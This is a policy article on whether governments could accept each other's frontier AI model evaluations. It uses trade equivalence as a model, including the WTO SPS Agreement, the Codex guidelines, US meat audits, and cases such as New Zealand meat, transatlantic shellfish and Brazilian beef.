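# Could countries accept each other's frontier model evaluations? Lessons from equivalence agreements in trade

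## What does it mean to accept another country's safety evaluation?

A government accepts a foreign safety evaluation when it relies on another country's tests or safety decisions instead of repeating them. Governments have done this for decades with food, electrical goods and chemicals. Some agree only to use a foreign laboratory's measurements, while others admit any product a foreign regulator has approved. It is an open question whether any such arrangement could work for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available.

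The question matters in practice because models cross borders quickly. A developer can offer a new model in most of the world within days, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is available in every country at once. Several governments may then want to know whether the model is dangerous, and they do not all test in the same way. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains, from cyber to mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, perform like closed models released four to seven months before them.

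These findings are compatible because the two institutes measured different things. But a third government without its own testers would have to work out which finding to rely on and for what purpose. More generally, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), says that tests of the same model may lead to different conclusions under different risk classifications, benchmarks and adversarial tests.

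### What evaluators produce

CAISI and AISI are AI institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced AI models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where developers built both open models above, is not a member.

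A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers also run these tests and act on the results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use and released the model.

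Results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Even in routine testing, scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the token budget (roughly, how much text the model may process).

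Evaluation results can feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A model with a dangerous capability may still have a sound safety case if the evidence for its safeguards is strong. However, governments may want different kinds of safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions emphasise capability thresholds while others emphasise access controls or human oversight, and that standards of evidence also vary.

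In trade law, conformity assessment is testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a country's requirements. A dangerous-capability evaluation resembles it only in part, because it often produces a measurement that somebody still has to interpret. A product test can end in a pass or a fail because the requirement already exists.

### One kettle, four arrangements

Suppose a company makes electric kettles in one country and wants to sell them in another. Both governments worry that a kettle could catch fire if it boils dry. The exporting country requires a switch that cuts the power. The importing country has no rule about switches but requires a body that won't catch fire.

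Harmonisation means making the two countries' rules or methods the same. If both adopt the switch, the factory can build one kettle for both markets. A common rule does not by itself end double testing, because the importing country may still insist on checking every new design in its own laboratory.

Under outcome equivalence, both countries keep their own rules, but the accepting country recognizes that the other's measures achieve the level of protection it requires. For example, an importing country decides how much fire risk it will tolerate, concludes that a foreign kettle's switch keeps the risk within that limit, and admits the kettle even though it does not comply with the country's own rule. *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) explains that World Trade Organization rules require countries to accept equivalent food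 safety measures if the exporting country can prove that they achieve the required level of protection.

Under a mutual recognition agreement on conformity assessment, each country usually keeps its own rules but accepts tests done in the other country. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a kettle against the importing country's rule, and the importing country accepts the certificate. If that rule requires a fireproof body, the factory must still build one, but it avoids a second round of testing abroad.

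Mutual acceptance of data commits a country to less. The exporting country's laboratory boils the kettle dry and records that the base reached, say, 180 degrees. The importing country accepts the figure without repeating the measurement, then decides for itself whether 180 degrees is safe enough. The two countries may reach opposite decisions from the same figure without breaking the agreement.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish between these arrangements. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes "mutual recognition agreements" that would let an AI system certified in one region operate in another, based on equivalent standards and a shared baseline. In trade terms, this is outcome equivalence with some harmonisation, and it requires much more of a government than a mutual recognition agreement for kettles does.

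*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguishes the alignment of rules from the alignment of institutions, which can extend to institutions recognising each other's functions. It also warns against agreement on a lowest common denominator. The report is about model documentation, but the warning also applies to evaluations, and most directly to harmonisation, because two countries that must share one rule may settle on the weaker one. Outcome equivalence, at least in principle, lets the importing country keep its chosen level of protection.

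### Four things a country can accept

Whatever the legal form, a government has to decide how much of another country's work it will accept without redoing it. The table lists four possibilities, from least to most trust.

| What the country accepts | For the kettle | For a frontier model | What the country still does itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test data | The recorded temperature | Scores, transcripts and test settings | Interprets the data and makes the safety decision |
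| A foreign tester's competence | A certificate that the kettle meets the importing country's rule | A foreign institute's answer to a question that the accepting country set | Sets the requirement and makes the safety decision |
| A foreign safety decision | A ruling that this kettle is safe to sell | A ruling that this model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release | Checks that the ruling delivers the protection it requires |
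| A whole foreign regulatory system | Every kettle that the foreign regulator admits | Every model that the foreign regulator clears, now or later | Reviews the system from time to time |

Mutual acceptance of data belongs in the first row and mutual recognition of conformity assessment in the second. Outcome equivalence can cover a single decision or a whole system. Harmonisation has no row because two countries could harmonise everything without accepting anything from each other, although common methods make every kind of acceptance easier.

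Accepting a tester's data is harder to separate from trusting its competence for AI than for kettles. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives scores, token budgets and the agent software it used, and another institute could reuse much of that. But one score, 44% on a software test called PortBench, comes from a benchmark that CAISI built and has not made public. A foreign government cannot inspect the tasks behind that score, so it has to trust CAISI if it uses the score. There are good reasons for such secrecy. A paper by the Canadian institute, as summarised by AISI, argues for as much openness as possible but also for withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological or cyber threats, to prevent misuse and to stop test content from contaminating later results.

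A country needs some basis for trusting another country's tester. The first guidance document from the institutes' network, completed in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, improving elicitation and keeping logs. Such guidance describes competent work but doesn't confirm that a particular laboratory does it. In product testing, an authorised body formally confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent, a process called accreditation.

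Accepting a safety decision is a larger step, because a decision contains judgement as well as measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates this, although the decision there was made by the developer and not a government. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It based the second conclusion on judgement rather than a score. The model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Another expert with the same results might give those weaknesses less weight. A government that accepted a foreign decision of this type would be accepting the evaluator's judgement as well as the test results.

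When a government accepts another country's whole system, it stops looking at individual models. It relies on that country's laws and inspectors, and on how they respond when something goes wrong, including for models that do not exist yet. In Delev and Greaves Siew's reading of trade law, the obligation to grant equivalence covers individual food-safety measures, and an importing country can choose whether to extend it to entire systems.

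### What acceptance saves, and what it gives up

Accepting another country's evaluation can avoid repeated work. A developer that faces five institutes may otherwise have to arrange access and answer technical questions five times, and users in countries that require approval before release have to wait for the model. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations that vary little between regions would cut companies' costs and make it easier to operate across borders, but it does not estimate the savings.

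Accepting another country's evaluation may spare a country only a modest amount of testing at present. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes separate agreements with the US and UK institutes, CAISI and AISI, that cover different work. With CAISI, the company is developing methods for adversarial assessment, which means probing a system for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. With AISI, it is studying high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts. Even if the UK accepted all of CAISI's findings, much of AISI's work would remain. Acceptance also can't waive a legal testing requirement in a country that doesn't require tests before release.

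Scarce expertise is a better reason to accept another country's evaluation. In a paper that AISI also summarises, the French institute notes that evaluators have limited time, computing power, access and expertise, and advises them to ask first which decision their work will inform. Many governments have even fewer of these resources. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing. For a country without them, a foreign evaluation may be the only serious test available. Accepting it gives the country a first check without replacing any of its own.

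A country that can test models itself loses a second check when it accepts another country's evaluation. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro roughly matching American models about two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them not public, and found it closer to a model about eight months old. Underestimating a model's capabilities would be more worrying, because if the first evaluator fails to elicit a dangerous capability, every country that has agreed not to retest the model will miss it too.

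### What governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an agreement under which governments accept each other's frontier model evaluations as equivalent. The closest documents cover shared methods and information.

The most ambitious is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The leaders of nine countries, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November together with nine companies. The United States and China are not signatories. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format so that others can compare them. The declaration does not oblige any signatory to rely on another's findings.

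Agreements between pairs of countries don't commit them to accept each other's evaluation results either. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) applies the word "recognition" to good security practices under compatible standards, not to evaluation results. On evaluations, the two governments promise regular exchanges about methods and best practice and will explore "coordinated" activities. According to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Australian institutes will share information on advanced capabilities and collaborate on testing.

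Qiao and colleagues propose that governments begin with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, and only then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They do not specify whether "results" means the measurements or the safety conclusions that a government draws from them. The Paris signatories have promised to share some measurements. If they do, other governments will have foreign test data but no obligation to use it.

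## How do food authorities judge that a different system protects equally well?

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have had a duty to accept equivalent food safety measures since 1995, under Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), usually known as the SPS Agreement. The AI declarations contain no comparable duty.

An importing country might require factories that make ready-to-eat sausages to kill harmful bacteria with one strong heat treatment. Factories in the exporting country might instead cook the sausages more gently and then put the sealed packs under very high pressure, which also kills bacteria. The exporting country would want to sell these sausages to the importing country without rebuilding its factories.

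### The duty in Article 4

Under the first sentence of Article 4, importing countries "shall accept" other members' measures as equivalent "even if these measures differ from their own". So the importing country can't reject the sausages merely because the factory never used strong heat. It also can't reject them merely because every other supplier uses strong heat, since the sentence also covers measures that differ from those of other countries trading in the same product.

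The duty applies only if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that its measures work, so the burden of proof is on the exporter. If the evidence for the pressure treatment is weak, the importing country can refuse equivalence without showing that the sausages are dangerous. Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that the agreement in effect gives importing countries a right to refuse, as long as they respect their other obligations, including having a scientific basis for their own rules.

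The exporting country has to meet the importing country's appropriate level of protection, which is the degree of safety the importing country has chosen. It doesn't matter whether the exporting country considers its food safe enough for its own people.

Written evidence may not be enough. On request, the exporting country must give the importing country reasonable access "for inspection, testing and other relevant procedures". Officials from the importing country could visit the sausage factory, watch the pressure equipment in operation and take samples.

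The second paragraph of Article 4 requires members to consult, on request, with the aim of reaching equivalence agreements. Delev and Greaves Siew read this as a duty to talk but not to sign. They add that the WTO rule against discrimination may deter importing countries from signing. If another exporting country supplies equally good evidence, it can ask for the same treatment, and the importing country then needs a legitimate reason to refuse.

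### Whose level of protection counts?

UNCTAD's *Training Module on the WTO Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (2005) lists several reasons why countries choose different levels of protection, including geography, the prevalence of disease, cultural and religious values, and the money available for enforcement. A country can express its level in words or as a number, such as a maximum rate of illness. However, the WTO's Appellate Body held in a dispute over Australia's salmon imports that the level can't be so vague that the agreement's rules become impossible to apply.

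When choosing a level of protection, members should also take into account the aim of minimising harm to trade. They must avoid arbitrary differences between the levels they choose in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or disguise a trade restriction. A government that tolerated a substantial risk from domestic cheese, but almost no risk of a similar kind from imported sausages, might have to justify the difference.

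Judging equivalence is harder when the importing country misses its own target. Suppose it aims for no more than one illness per million servings of sausage, but domestic and foreign sausages both cause three. Read literally, Article 4 would allow the country to refuse the foreign sausages for missing its target, even though they are as safe as those already in its shops.

Delev and Greaves Siew reject that reading and argue that the exporter only has to achieve as much protection as the importing country's own measures do. Otherwise a government could set an ambitious target, let its own producers miss it and use it to exclude foreign ones. The negotiating history and the WTO committee's later decision on equivalence support their view, but the wording of Article 4 doesn't settle the matter.

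### What the WTO committee added

Article 4 contains no timetable and doesn't specify what an importing country must reveal about its reasoning. The WTO's SPS committee adopted a decision on these points in 2001, after members had found the article difficult to apply. Developing countries in particular had struggled to get their measures accepted. The decision and the committee's later clarifications are in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018).

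The committee began with what the importing country should disclose, because an exporter can't prove that it meets a standard it doesn't know. If asked, the importing country should explain the purpose of its measure, identify the risks and indicate the level of protection it wants. It should also provide its risk assessment or a technical justification based on an international standard. In the sausage case, it would name the bacterium it is worried about and share the analysis behind its heat rule.

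The importing country must then respond to a request for equivalence, normally within six months. The committee set no deadline for the final judgement.

Past trade should make the process faster. If the importing country has bought meat from the exporter for years, its officials know something about the foreign inspectors and their methods. The committee agreed that they should use this knowledge and not ask for the same information again unless it needs updating. They should also ask for less information about low-risk products.

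A request for equivalence can worry an exporter because it invites foreign officials to look closely at an existing trade. The committee therefore ruled out suspending imports merely because a country has asked for recognition. The importing country may still act in an emergency. If it imposes a new restriction while a request is pending, the committee recommends that it explain the restriction immediately and fully, so that the exporter doesn't suspect retaliation.

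The committee also addressed cases where an importing country's own measure falls short of the level of protection it has chosen. If the exporter shows that its measure has the same effect as the importing country's, the importing country should still recognise the two as equivalent and deal with its own shortfall separately.

The decision is weaker than the treaty. Much of it uses "should", including the passages on disclosure and on measures with the same effect, but the passage on responding to requests uses "shall". Delev and Greaves Siew treat the decision as guidance on implementation and describe a WTO panel's view of the decision's legal value as ambiguous.

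### The Codex method

Neither the treaty nor the decision explains how to compare strong heat with gentle heat and pressure. The committee turned to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization. In response, the commission produced its *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003), which set out a non-binding procedure that two governments can follow.

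The exporting country first goes through the importing country's rules for the product and decides which ones it will follow and which ones it wants to replace with its own. The sausage exporter might accept the foreign rules on labelling, additives and factory hygiene and ask for equivalence only on the heat treatment, which leaves less to compare.

It then asks why the heat rule exists. The importing country explains the rule's purpose, how the rule achieves its level of protection and, where appropriate, how far it controls the hazard. If the concern is *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in chilled food, the country might answer that heating must leave almost none alive.

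Next, the importing country specifies an objective basis of comparison, which is the measure both sides will use to compare the two treatments. Codex asks it to specify this as precisely as possible, and the exporter can open a dialogue to seek agreement. The choice of measure can decide whether the exporter's treatment is accepted. The pressure treatment fails if the measure is the temperature at the centre of the sausage, however many bacteria it kills, but it has a chance if the measure is the number of bacteria that survive.

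With the basis in place, the exporting country prepares its submission, which might include laboratory trials of the pressure treatment, factory records and a risk assessment. The importing country reviews this evidence and decides whether the treatment achieves its level of protection. If it has doubts, it should explain them as early as possible and, if it can, suggest a remedy. The exporter can then send more data or change its proposal, perhaps by holding the packs under pressure for longer.

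Finally, the importing country announces its judgement within a reasonable time and gives reasons if it refuses. Codex recommends that the two countries try to resolve any disagreement but offers no mechanism. According to FAO's record of the drafting, the committee discussed at length how countries should settle such differences and decided the question was beyond the scope of the guidelines.

Equivalence has to be maintained after a positive judgement, so the two governments should consider from the start how they will do this and promptly tell each other about significant changes to their supporting programmes and infrastructure. If the exporting country halved the number of inspectors in its sausage factories, the importing country would need to know, even if the pressure treatment stayed the same.

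### A worked comparison

Food microbiologists have a formula that can serve as an objective basis of comparison:

H0 - ΣR + ΣI ≤ FSO

H0 is the initial contamination of the food. ΣR is the total of all reductions, such as those from cooking, and ΣI is the total of all increases, such as growth during storage. FSO stands for food safety objective, the highest level of the hazard that the food may contain when someone eats it. All the terms are in log10 units, so a change of one unit is a tenfold change.

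In a made-up example, raw sausage meat contains 100 bacteria per gram, so H0 is 2. The bacteria multiply tenfold before someone eats the sausage, so ΣI is 1. The FSO is -2, which means 0.01 bacteria per gram, or one bacterium per 100 grams. The inequality becomes 2 - ΣR + 1 ≤ -2, so ΣR must be at least 5, which means the factory has to kill at least 99.999% of the bacteria.

The importing country's heat treatment achieves a reduction of 5 in a single step, taking the count from 100 per gram to 0.001. Growth in storage then raises it to 0.01. In the exporting country, gentle cooking achieves a reduction of 3, to 0.1 per gram, and the pressure treatment achieves a further 2, to 0.001. Growth again raises the count to 0.01. Both sausages meet the objective exactly, although the factories share only part of their process.

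The formula works because the effects of heat and pressure can be measured in the same unit. Applying the method to AI models would also require a common unit.

Equal totals may still not mean equal protection. Adding 3 and 2 is valid only if pressure kills the bacteria that survive cooking as easily as it kills others, which the exporter would have to test. Bacteria must also grow by the same amount in storage under both systems. If the exporter gave its sausages a longer shelf life and ΣI rose to 2, its factories would need a total reduction of 6.

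Treatments also vary from batch to batch. Suppose the reduction from each step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 log units, and the two steps vary independently. For 99% of batches to reach a reduction of 5 log units, the single heat step would have to average about 5.7. The two-step process would have to average about 6.0 in total, because it has two sources of variation.

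However, the other country's two-step process does better when a treatment fails. If the strong heat treatment failed completely, the sausages would contain 1,000 bacteria per gram when eaten. If only the pressure treatment failed, the other country's sausages would contain one per gram, and if only the gentle cooking failed, they would contain ten. All these results are far above the limit, but one regulator might prefer the two-step process because its failures are less severe, while another might prefer a single step that is easier to monitor.

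### Where measurement stops

Codex asks governments to use numbers as far as possible, but doesn't expect them for everything. It sorts food safety measures into three categories and describes the likely basis of comparison for each.

| Type of measure | Example | Likely basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Specific requirements for processes, equipment and tests | How far a heat treatment reduces bacteria | Quantitative |
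| Design and running of control programmes | Whether factories set suitable limits at the critical steps and act when they exceed them | A mixture |
| Infrastructure, such as laws and administration | Whether food law can achieve broad safety goals | Qualitative |

Even a fully quantitative comparison depends on choices that laboratory tests can't settle. The importing country decides how much illness it will tolerate. Turning that into a limit on bacteria requires estimating how much sausage people eat and how likely a given dose is to make them ill. The importing country also decides how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain. Codex tells it to consider variability and other sources of uncertainty but doesn't specify, for example, whether 95% or 99.9% of batches must meet the limit.

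Regulators may also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Delev and Greaves Siew note that regulators can use different metrics or give different weight to the same kind of data. An exporting country that loses such an argument has limited recourse, because a WTO panel would apparently ask only whether the importing country decided in good faith.

Food authorities also formally consider their experience of the exporting country's controls and their confidence in them. An importing country that knows these controls well, and agrees that they meet its import requirements, may look only at the measure in question. If the trade is new, it needs to examine the rest of the relevant control system too. Two exporters with identical laboratory data can therefore face very different reviews. Relying on experience saves work but favours established trading partners.

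Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt (2024), in *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems*, argue that governments underuse the Codex guidelines mainly because they don't trust each other enough. In their experience, officials often look for reasons to refuse recognition out of protectionism. All three have held senior posts in Codex, so they know the negotiations well but also have a reason to blame governments rather than the guidelines. The guidelines do allow such refusals, because a government can usually find some uncertainty in the data to justify one.

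### Judging a whole system

A country that exports hundreds of foods can't easily defend every treatment separately. In November 2023, Codex adopted guidelines on recognising the equivalence of national food control systems, in whole or in part. As Wearne and colleagues describe them, the importing country examines how the exporting government sets policy and how it designs, runs, monitors and reviews its controls, from production to sale. The exporter can limit its request to seafood, for example, or even to canned seafood.

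At this level, the importing country judges whether a foreign authority can control many different hazards, including ones that appear after the review, so the question cannot be settled with a single inequality. Laboratory results still matter, but mainly as evidence that the authority does its job.

The new guidelines did not replace the 2003 guidelines on single measures. BAFS, the standards bureau of the Philippine agriculture department, based a national standard, *Judgment of Equivalence of Food Inspection and Certification Systems* (2025), on the 2003 text. Codex is trying to merge its guidelines on single measures and whole systems with a third text, from 1999, on how to draft equivalence agreements.

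The merger has been slow. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 27th Session* (2024) says that the responsible committee, meeting in Cairns, Australia, sent the draft back for rewriting. The United States wanted a clear distinction between equivalence for single measures and for systems. Participants also discussed keeping the 1999 text's principle that a country can accept another's system as equivalent without having its own accepted in return. Codex Alimentarius' *Norway hosts intersessional work to progress key texts* reports that working groups later met in Oslo to prepare the text. The committee met again in Perth in October 2026.

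### How the United States judges foreign meat

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, judges the equivalence of entire foreign inspection systems. A sausage company's government, rather than the company itself, has to apply and show that the country's meat inspection system protects as well as the American one.

The foreign authority first answers a detailed questionnaire and sends FSIS its laws, regulations and inspection instructions. FSIS reviews these documents under six headings: government oversight, legal authority and food safety rules, sanitation, hazard control plans in factories, testing for chemical residues, and testing for microbes.

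If the documents are satisfactory, FSIS sends auditors to the country. They visit the authority's headquarters, local inspection offices, laboratories, and selected slaughterhouses and processing plants. They check whether inspectors follow the written procedures and whether the central authority really controls the inspectors. FSIS also invites public comment before it makes a new country eligible.

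Once a country is eligible, its own authority, rather than FSIS, certifies the plants that may export to the United States. FSIS continues to review documents and carry out audits, because a system may change after FSIS has judged it equivalent.

The last check takes place when the meat arrives. FSIS calls this reinspection because foreign inspectors have already inspected it. American inspectors check every shipment's certificate, labels and general condition. They examine some shipments in more detail, sometimes with laboratory tests for bacteria or chemical residues. If a shipment fails, FSIS examines later shipments from the same plant more closely.

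Border tests can't replace the earlier work. Suppose a shipment of sausages contains exactly the permitted 0.01 bacteria per gram, spread at random. A 25-gram sample would contain 0.25 bacteria on average, and a perfect test would find at least one only about 22% of the time. At ten times the permitted level, the test would still miss the contamination about 8% of the time. Authorities can't test every pack, because testing would destroy the product.

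FSIS therefore depends mostly on the daily work of foreign inspectors it seldom sees. Its auditors can count missing records and failed laboratory tests, but no formula determines from those counts whether a system is equivalent. Officials have to decide whether a fault is confined to one plant or shows that the foreign authority has lost control of its system.

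## Where has food equivalence worked, stalled or been withdrawn?

Governments have told the WTO about very few equivalence decisions. Delev and Greaves Siew searched its records and found 11 notifications by January 2024, 29 years after Article 4 took effect. The United States made eight, and the Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Panama made one each. In 2025 alone, members sent the WTO 2,496 notifications of all kinds about food, animal and plant health, according to Food Safety News' *Overall SPS notices up but EU submissions fall* (2026).

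The figure of 11 understates how often countries rely on equivalence. None of the notifications came from the European Union, although it has equivalence agreements with New Zealand, Canada and Chile. Governments have explained that they rarely formally call such bilateral deals equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew also mention 36 recognition decisions since 1995, but don't explain how this relates to the 11. Even 36 would be little more than one a year, in an organisation with more than 160 members.

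Exporting countries would like more recognition of equivalence. Of the 575 trade concerns that members had raised in the WTO's SPS committee, 57 involved equivalence, and in 23 of those a developing country raised the concern about a developed one.

### New Zealand's meat in Europe

The EU and New Zealand signed a veterinary agreement in December 1996, which applied provisionally for six years before taking full effect. Europe was then New Zealand's largest market for farm exports, and the NZ Herald put sheepmeat sales alone at more than $1.4 billion a year.

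The *Agreement between the European Community and New Zealand on sanitary measures* (1997), published in the Official Journal, gives each type of product its own status instead of declaring the two sides' whole systems equivalent. With full equivalence, an exporter follows its own country's rules, and the health certificate states that the other side has recognised them. Some products have equivalence in principle, with minor issues to resolve. For others, the exporter has to meet the importing side's requirements. Where the two sides had not finished an assessment, they set target dates and let trade continue on the importing side's conditions, so an argument about one product did not delay the others.

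The original agreement also left out some difficult subjects, including food additives, labelling and limits on bacteria. The two sides later partly solved the problem of bacteria by recognising each other's systems for monitoring and testing fish and dairy products, while accepting that their limits might differ. Exporters still have to meet the limit in the country where they sell the food.

Physical border checks, in which officials open a consignment and examine the goods, have fallen substantially. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1084* (2015) approved a cut in these checks from 2% to 1% of consignments of New Zealand animal products for human consumption, citing the "high level of performance and reliability" of the trade. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2129* (2019) set the normal rates at 15% for most meat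 and 30% for poultry meat and milk. EU officials would therefore open consignments of New Zealand lamb about one-fifteenth as often as those from a country without an equivalence agreement. They still check the documents for every consignment.

Fewer checks also mean lower fees. The EU charges New Zealand exporters 22.5% less than its standard inspection fee for animal products. The European Commission assumed that physical checks account for 25% of the fee and that New Zealand's goods undergo them at a tenth of the normal rate. Cutting that 25% by nine-tenths gives the 22.5% discount.

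The agreement has survived large changes on both sides. In 2012 New Zealand moved the meat inspection tasks concerned with quality from government inspectors to the meat companies, while the authority kept overall supervision. The EU examined the new rules and found them still equivalent. When the EU rewrote its own law on animal by-products, the two sides reviewed equivalence again and left the status of those products unchanged.

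Equivalence reviews take time even between partners that trust each other. New Zealand sent the EU files on its tests for shellfish toxins in 2003, 2006 and 2010 before the two sides agreed that their systems were equivalent. The amendments the Commission approved in February 2015 came out of joint committee meetings that began in March 2009.

Recognition also depends on which governments signed the agreement. The United Kingdom had used the EU's agreement with New Zealand as a member state, but needed its own after it left. It signed one in January 2019, and the UK government's *Agreement on Sanitary Measures Applicable to Trade in Live Animals* (2024) records that the treaty took effect on 1 January 2021.

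New Zealand has an even closer arrangement with Australia, which Delev and Greaves Siew credit with reducing duplicate testing and administrative costs. But the two countries have aligned many of their food standards, so much of its success comes from harmonisation. New Zealand's agreement with the EU is better evidence that equivalence can work between authorities that keep different rules.

### Chicken and shellfish across the Atlantic

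The United States and the EU signed their own veterinary equivalence agreement in 1999. It has achieved much less, and the best-known reason is a disagreement over chicken.

American processors commonly rinse chicken carcasses with antimicrobial solutions, such as chlorine dioxide, to kill *Salmonella* and other bacteria. EU law permits only drinking water unless the EU has approved another substance. European regulators try to keep contamination low on the farm and throughout slaughter, and they worry that a strong wash at the end could hide poor hygiene earlier. The rule has kept most American poultry out of the EU since 1997.

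Scientific advice did not end the dispute. In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority advised that four of the American treatments raised no safety concern for consumers under the proposed conditions of use. Other EU advisers said in 2008 that they lacked the data to fully assess the treatments' effects on the environment and on bacterial resistance. The Commission proposed that year to allow the four treatments, subject to conditions, but the member states' ministers rejected the proposal. The United States opened a WTO case in January 2009, but the case never reached a ruling.

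The EU wants hygienic production at every earlier stage as well as a low bacteria count on the finished carcass, so the United States can't prove its case with laboratory counts alone. The long dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones had a similar origin. Delev and Greaves Siew trace it to different approaches to risk, with the United States relying on its risk assessments and the EU on precaution. In 2009 the two sides settled on an import quota, which let some trade proceed without either accepting the other's view.

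Shellfish had better prospects because both sides wanted the same result, but trade was closed in both directions for more than a decade. Oysters, clams and mussels feed by filtering seawater, so they can collect bacteria and viruses from sewage, and people often eat them raw. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stopped accepting raw European shellfish in the 1980s. FDA's *Equivalence Determination Regarding the European Union Food Safety Control System* (2018) explains what followed. In June 2008 the European Commission asked for an equivalence decision that would let European shellfish back in. In March 2009 its auditors visited the United States and concluded that parts of the American system were not equivalent to the EU's. The EU closed its market to American shellfish in July 2010.

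The main technical difficulty was that the two authorities measured different things. American officials survey the area around a shellfish bed for sources of pollution and test the water. European officials had traditionally tested the flesh of the shellfish. Testing the flesh measures contamination in what people will eat, while a survey can reveal a sewage outlet that was not discharging on the day of the test.

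FDA experts compared the water and flesh standards statistically and judged the European method equivalent. But they wanted Europe to look harder for pollution sources and to prevent harvesting near them. The Commission had written new guides that covered surveys for these sources, and in 2013 a joint working group added instructions on buffer zones. The guides were voluntary for most European shellfish beds, but the Commission agreed to make them compulsory for any bed that supplied the United States.

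The final decision therefore combines equivalence with some harmonisation. FDA accepted Europe's flesh tests in place of its own water tests, but only for beds where growers and officials also follow the additional controls, so meeting the ordinary EU rules is not enough.

FDA and the Commission evaluated each other's systems from 2010 to 2016. FDA published its proposed decision in March 2018 and the final one in September 2020. *The Story Behind the Reopening of the Molluscan Shellfish Market* (Kirchner and Nalubola, 2020) describes this as the agency's first final equivalence determination for any food. Shellfish trade resumed in early 2022, more than 13 years after the Commission's request.

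When trade reopened, only Spain and the Netherlands could export raw shellfish to the United States, and only Massachusetts and Washington could export it to the EU. FDA and the Commission have agreed on a shorter procedure for adding other states and countries, so more trade should benefit from the work of the first review. Equivalence has not spread quickly to other foods. FDA's *Equivalence and Food Safety* lists the shellfish decision alongside discussions on dairy products with Canada, the EU and New Zealand, and on shellfish with New Zealand.

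### Brazilian beef

Brazil obtained recognition and then lost access to the US market within a year. In August 2016 FSIS, the US meat inspection agency, decided that Brazil's inspection system for fresh beef was equivalent to the US system, and exports began soon afterwards. In March 2017 Brazilian police accused meat companies of bribing government inspectors to overlook violations. FSIS responded by inspecting every shipment of Brazilian meat.

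The US Department of Agriculture suspended imports of fresh Brazilian beef on 22 June 2017. Since March, its Food Safety and Inspection Service had refused 11% of Brazil's fresh beef, compared with about 1% of shipments from the rest of the world. It had turned away 106 lots of Brazilian beef products, weighing about 1.9 million pounds, for reasons including public health, sanitary conditions and animal health. The department said none of the rejected meat had reached American consumers.

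Part of the gap between the two rates may come from closer inspection, because FSIS was examining every Brazilian shipment but only some shipments from other countries in detail. Closer inspection is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference, because Brazil's own inspectors should have removed much of this meat before it left the country. Some of it contained abscesses, which the Brazilian government blamed on reactions to a cattle vaccine. Even if the vaccine caused the abscesses, that does not explain why inspectors certified the beef.

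Brazil stopped shipments from five plants itself to try to avoid a general suspension, but the United States suspended imports of fresh beef from the whole country. Because Brazil's own authority chose which plants could export, its failure cast doubt even on plants where American officials had found no fault.

FSIS readmitted raw intact beef (whole cuts, not ground meat) from Brazil in February 2020, 32 months after suspending imports. Brazil first had to correct the failures and satisfy American auditors, who were not convinced by their 2019 visit and went back in January 2020.

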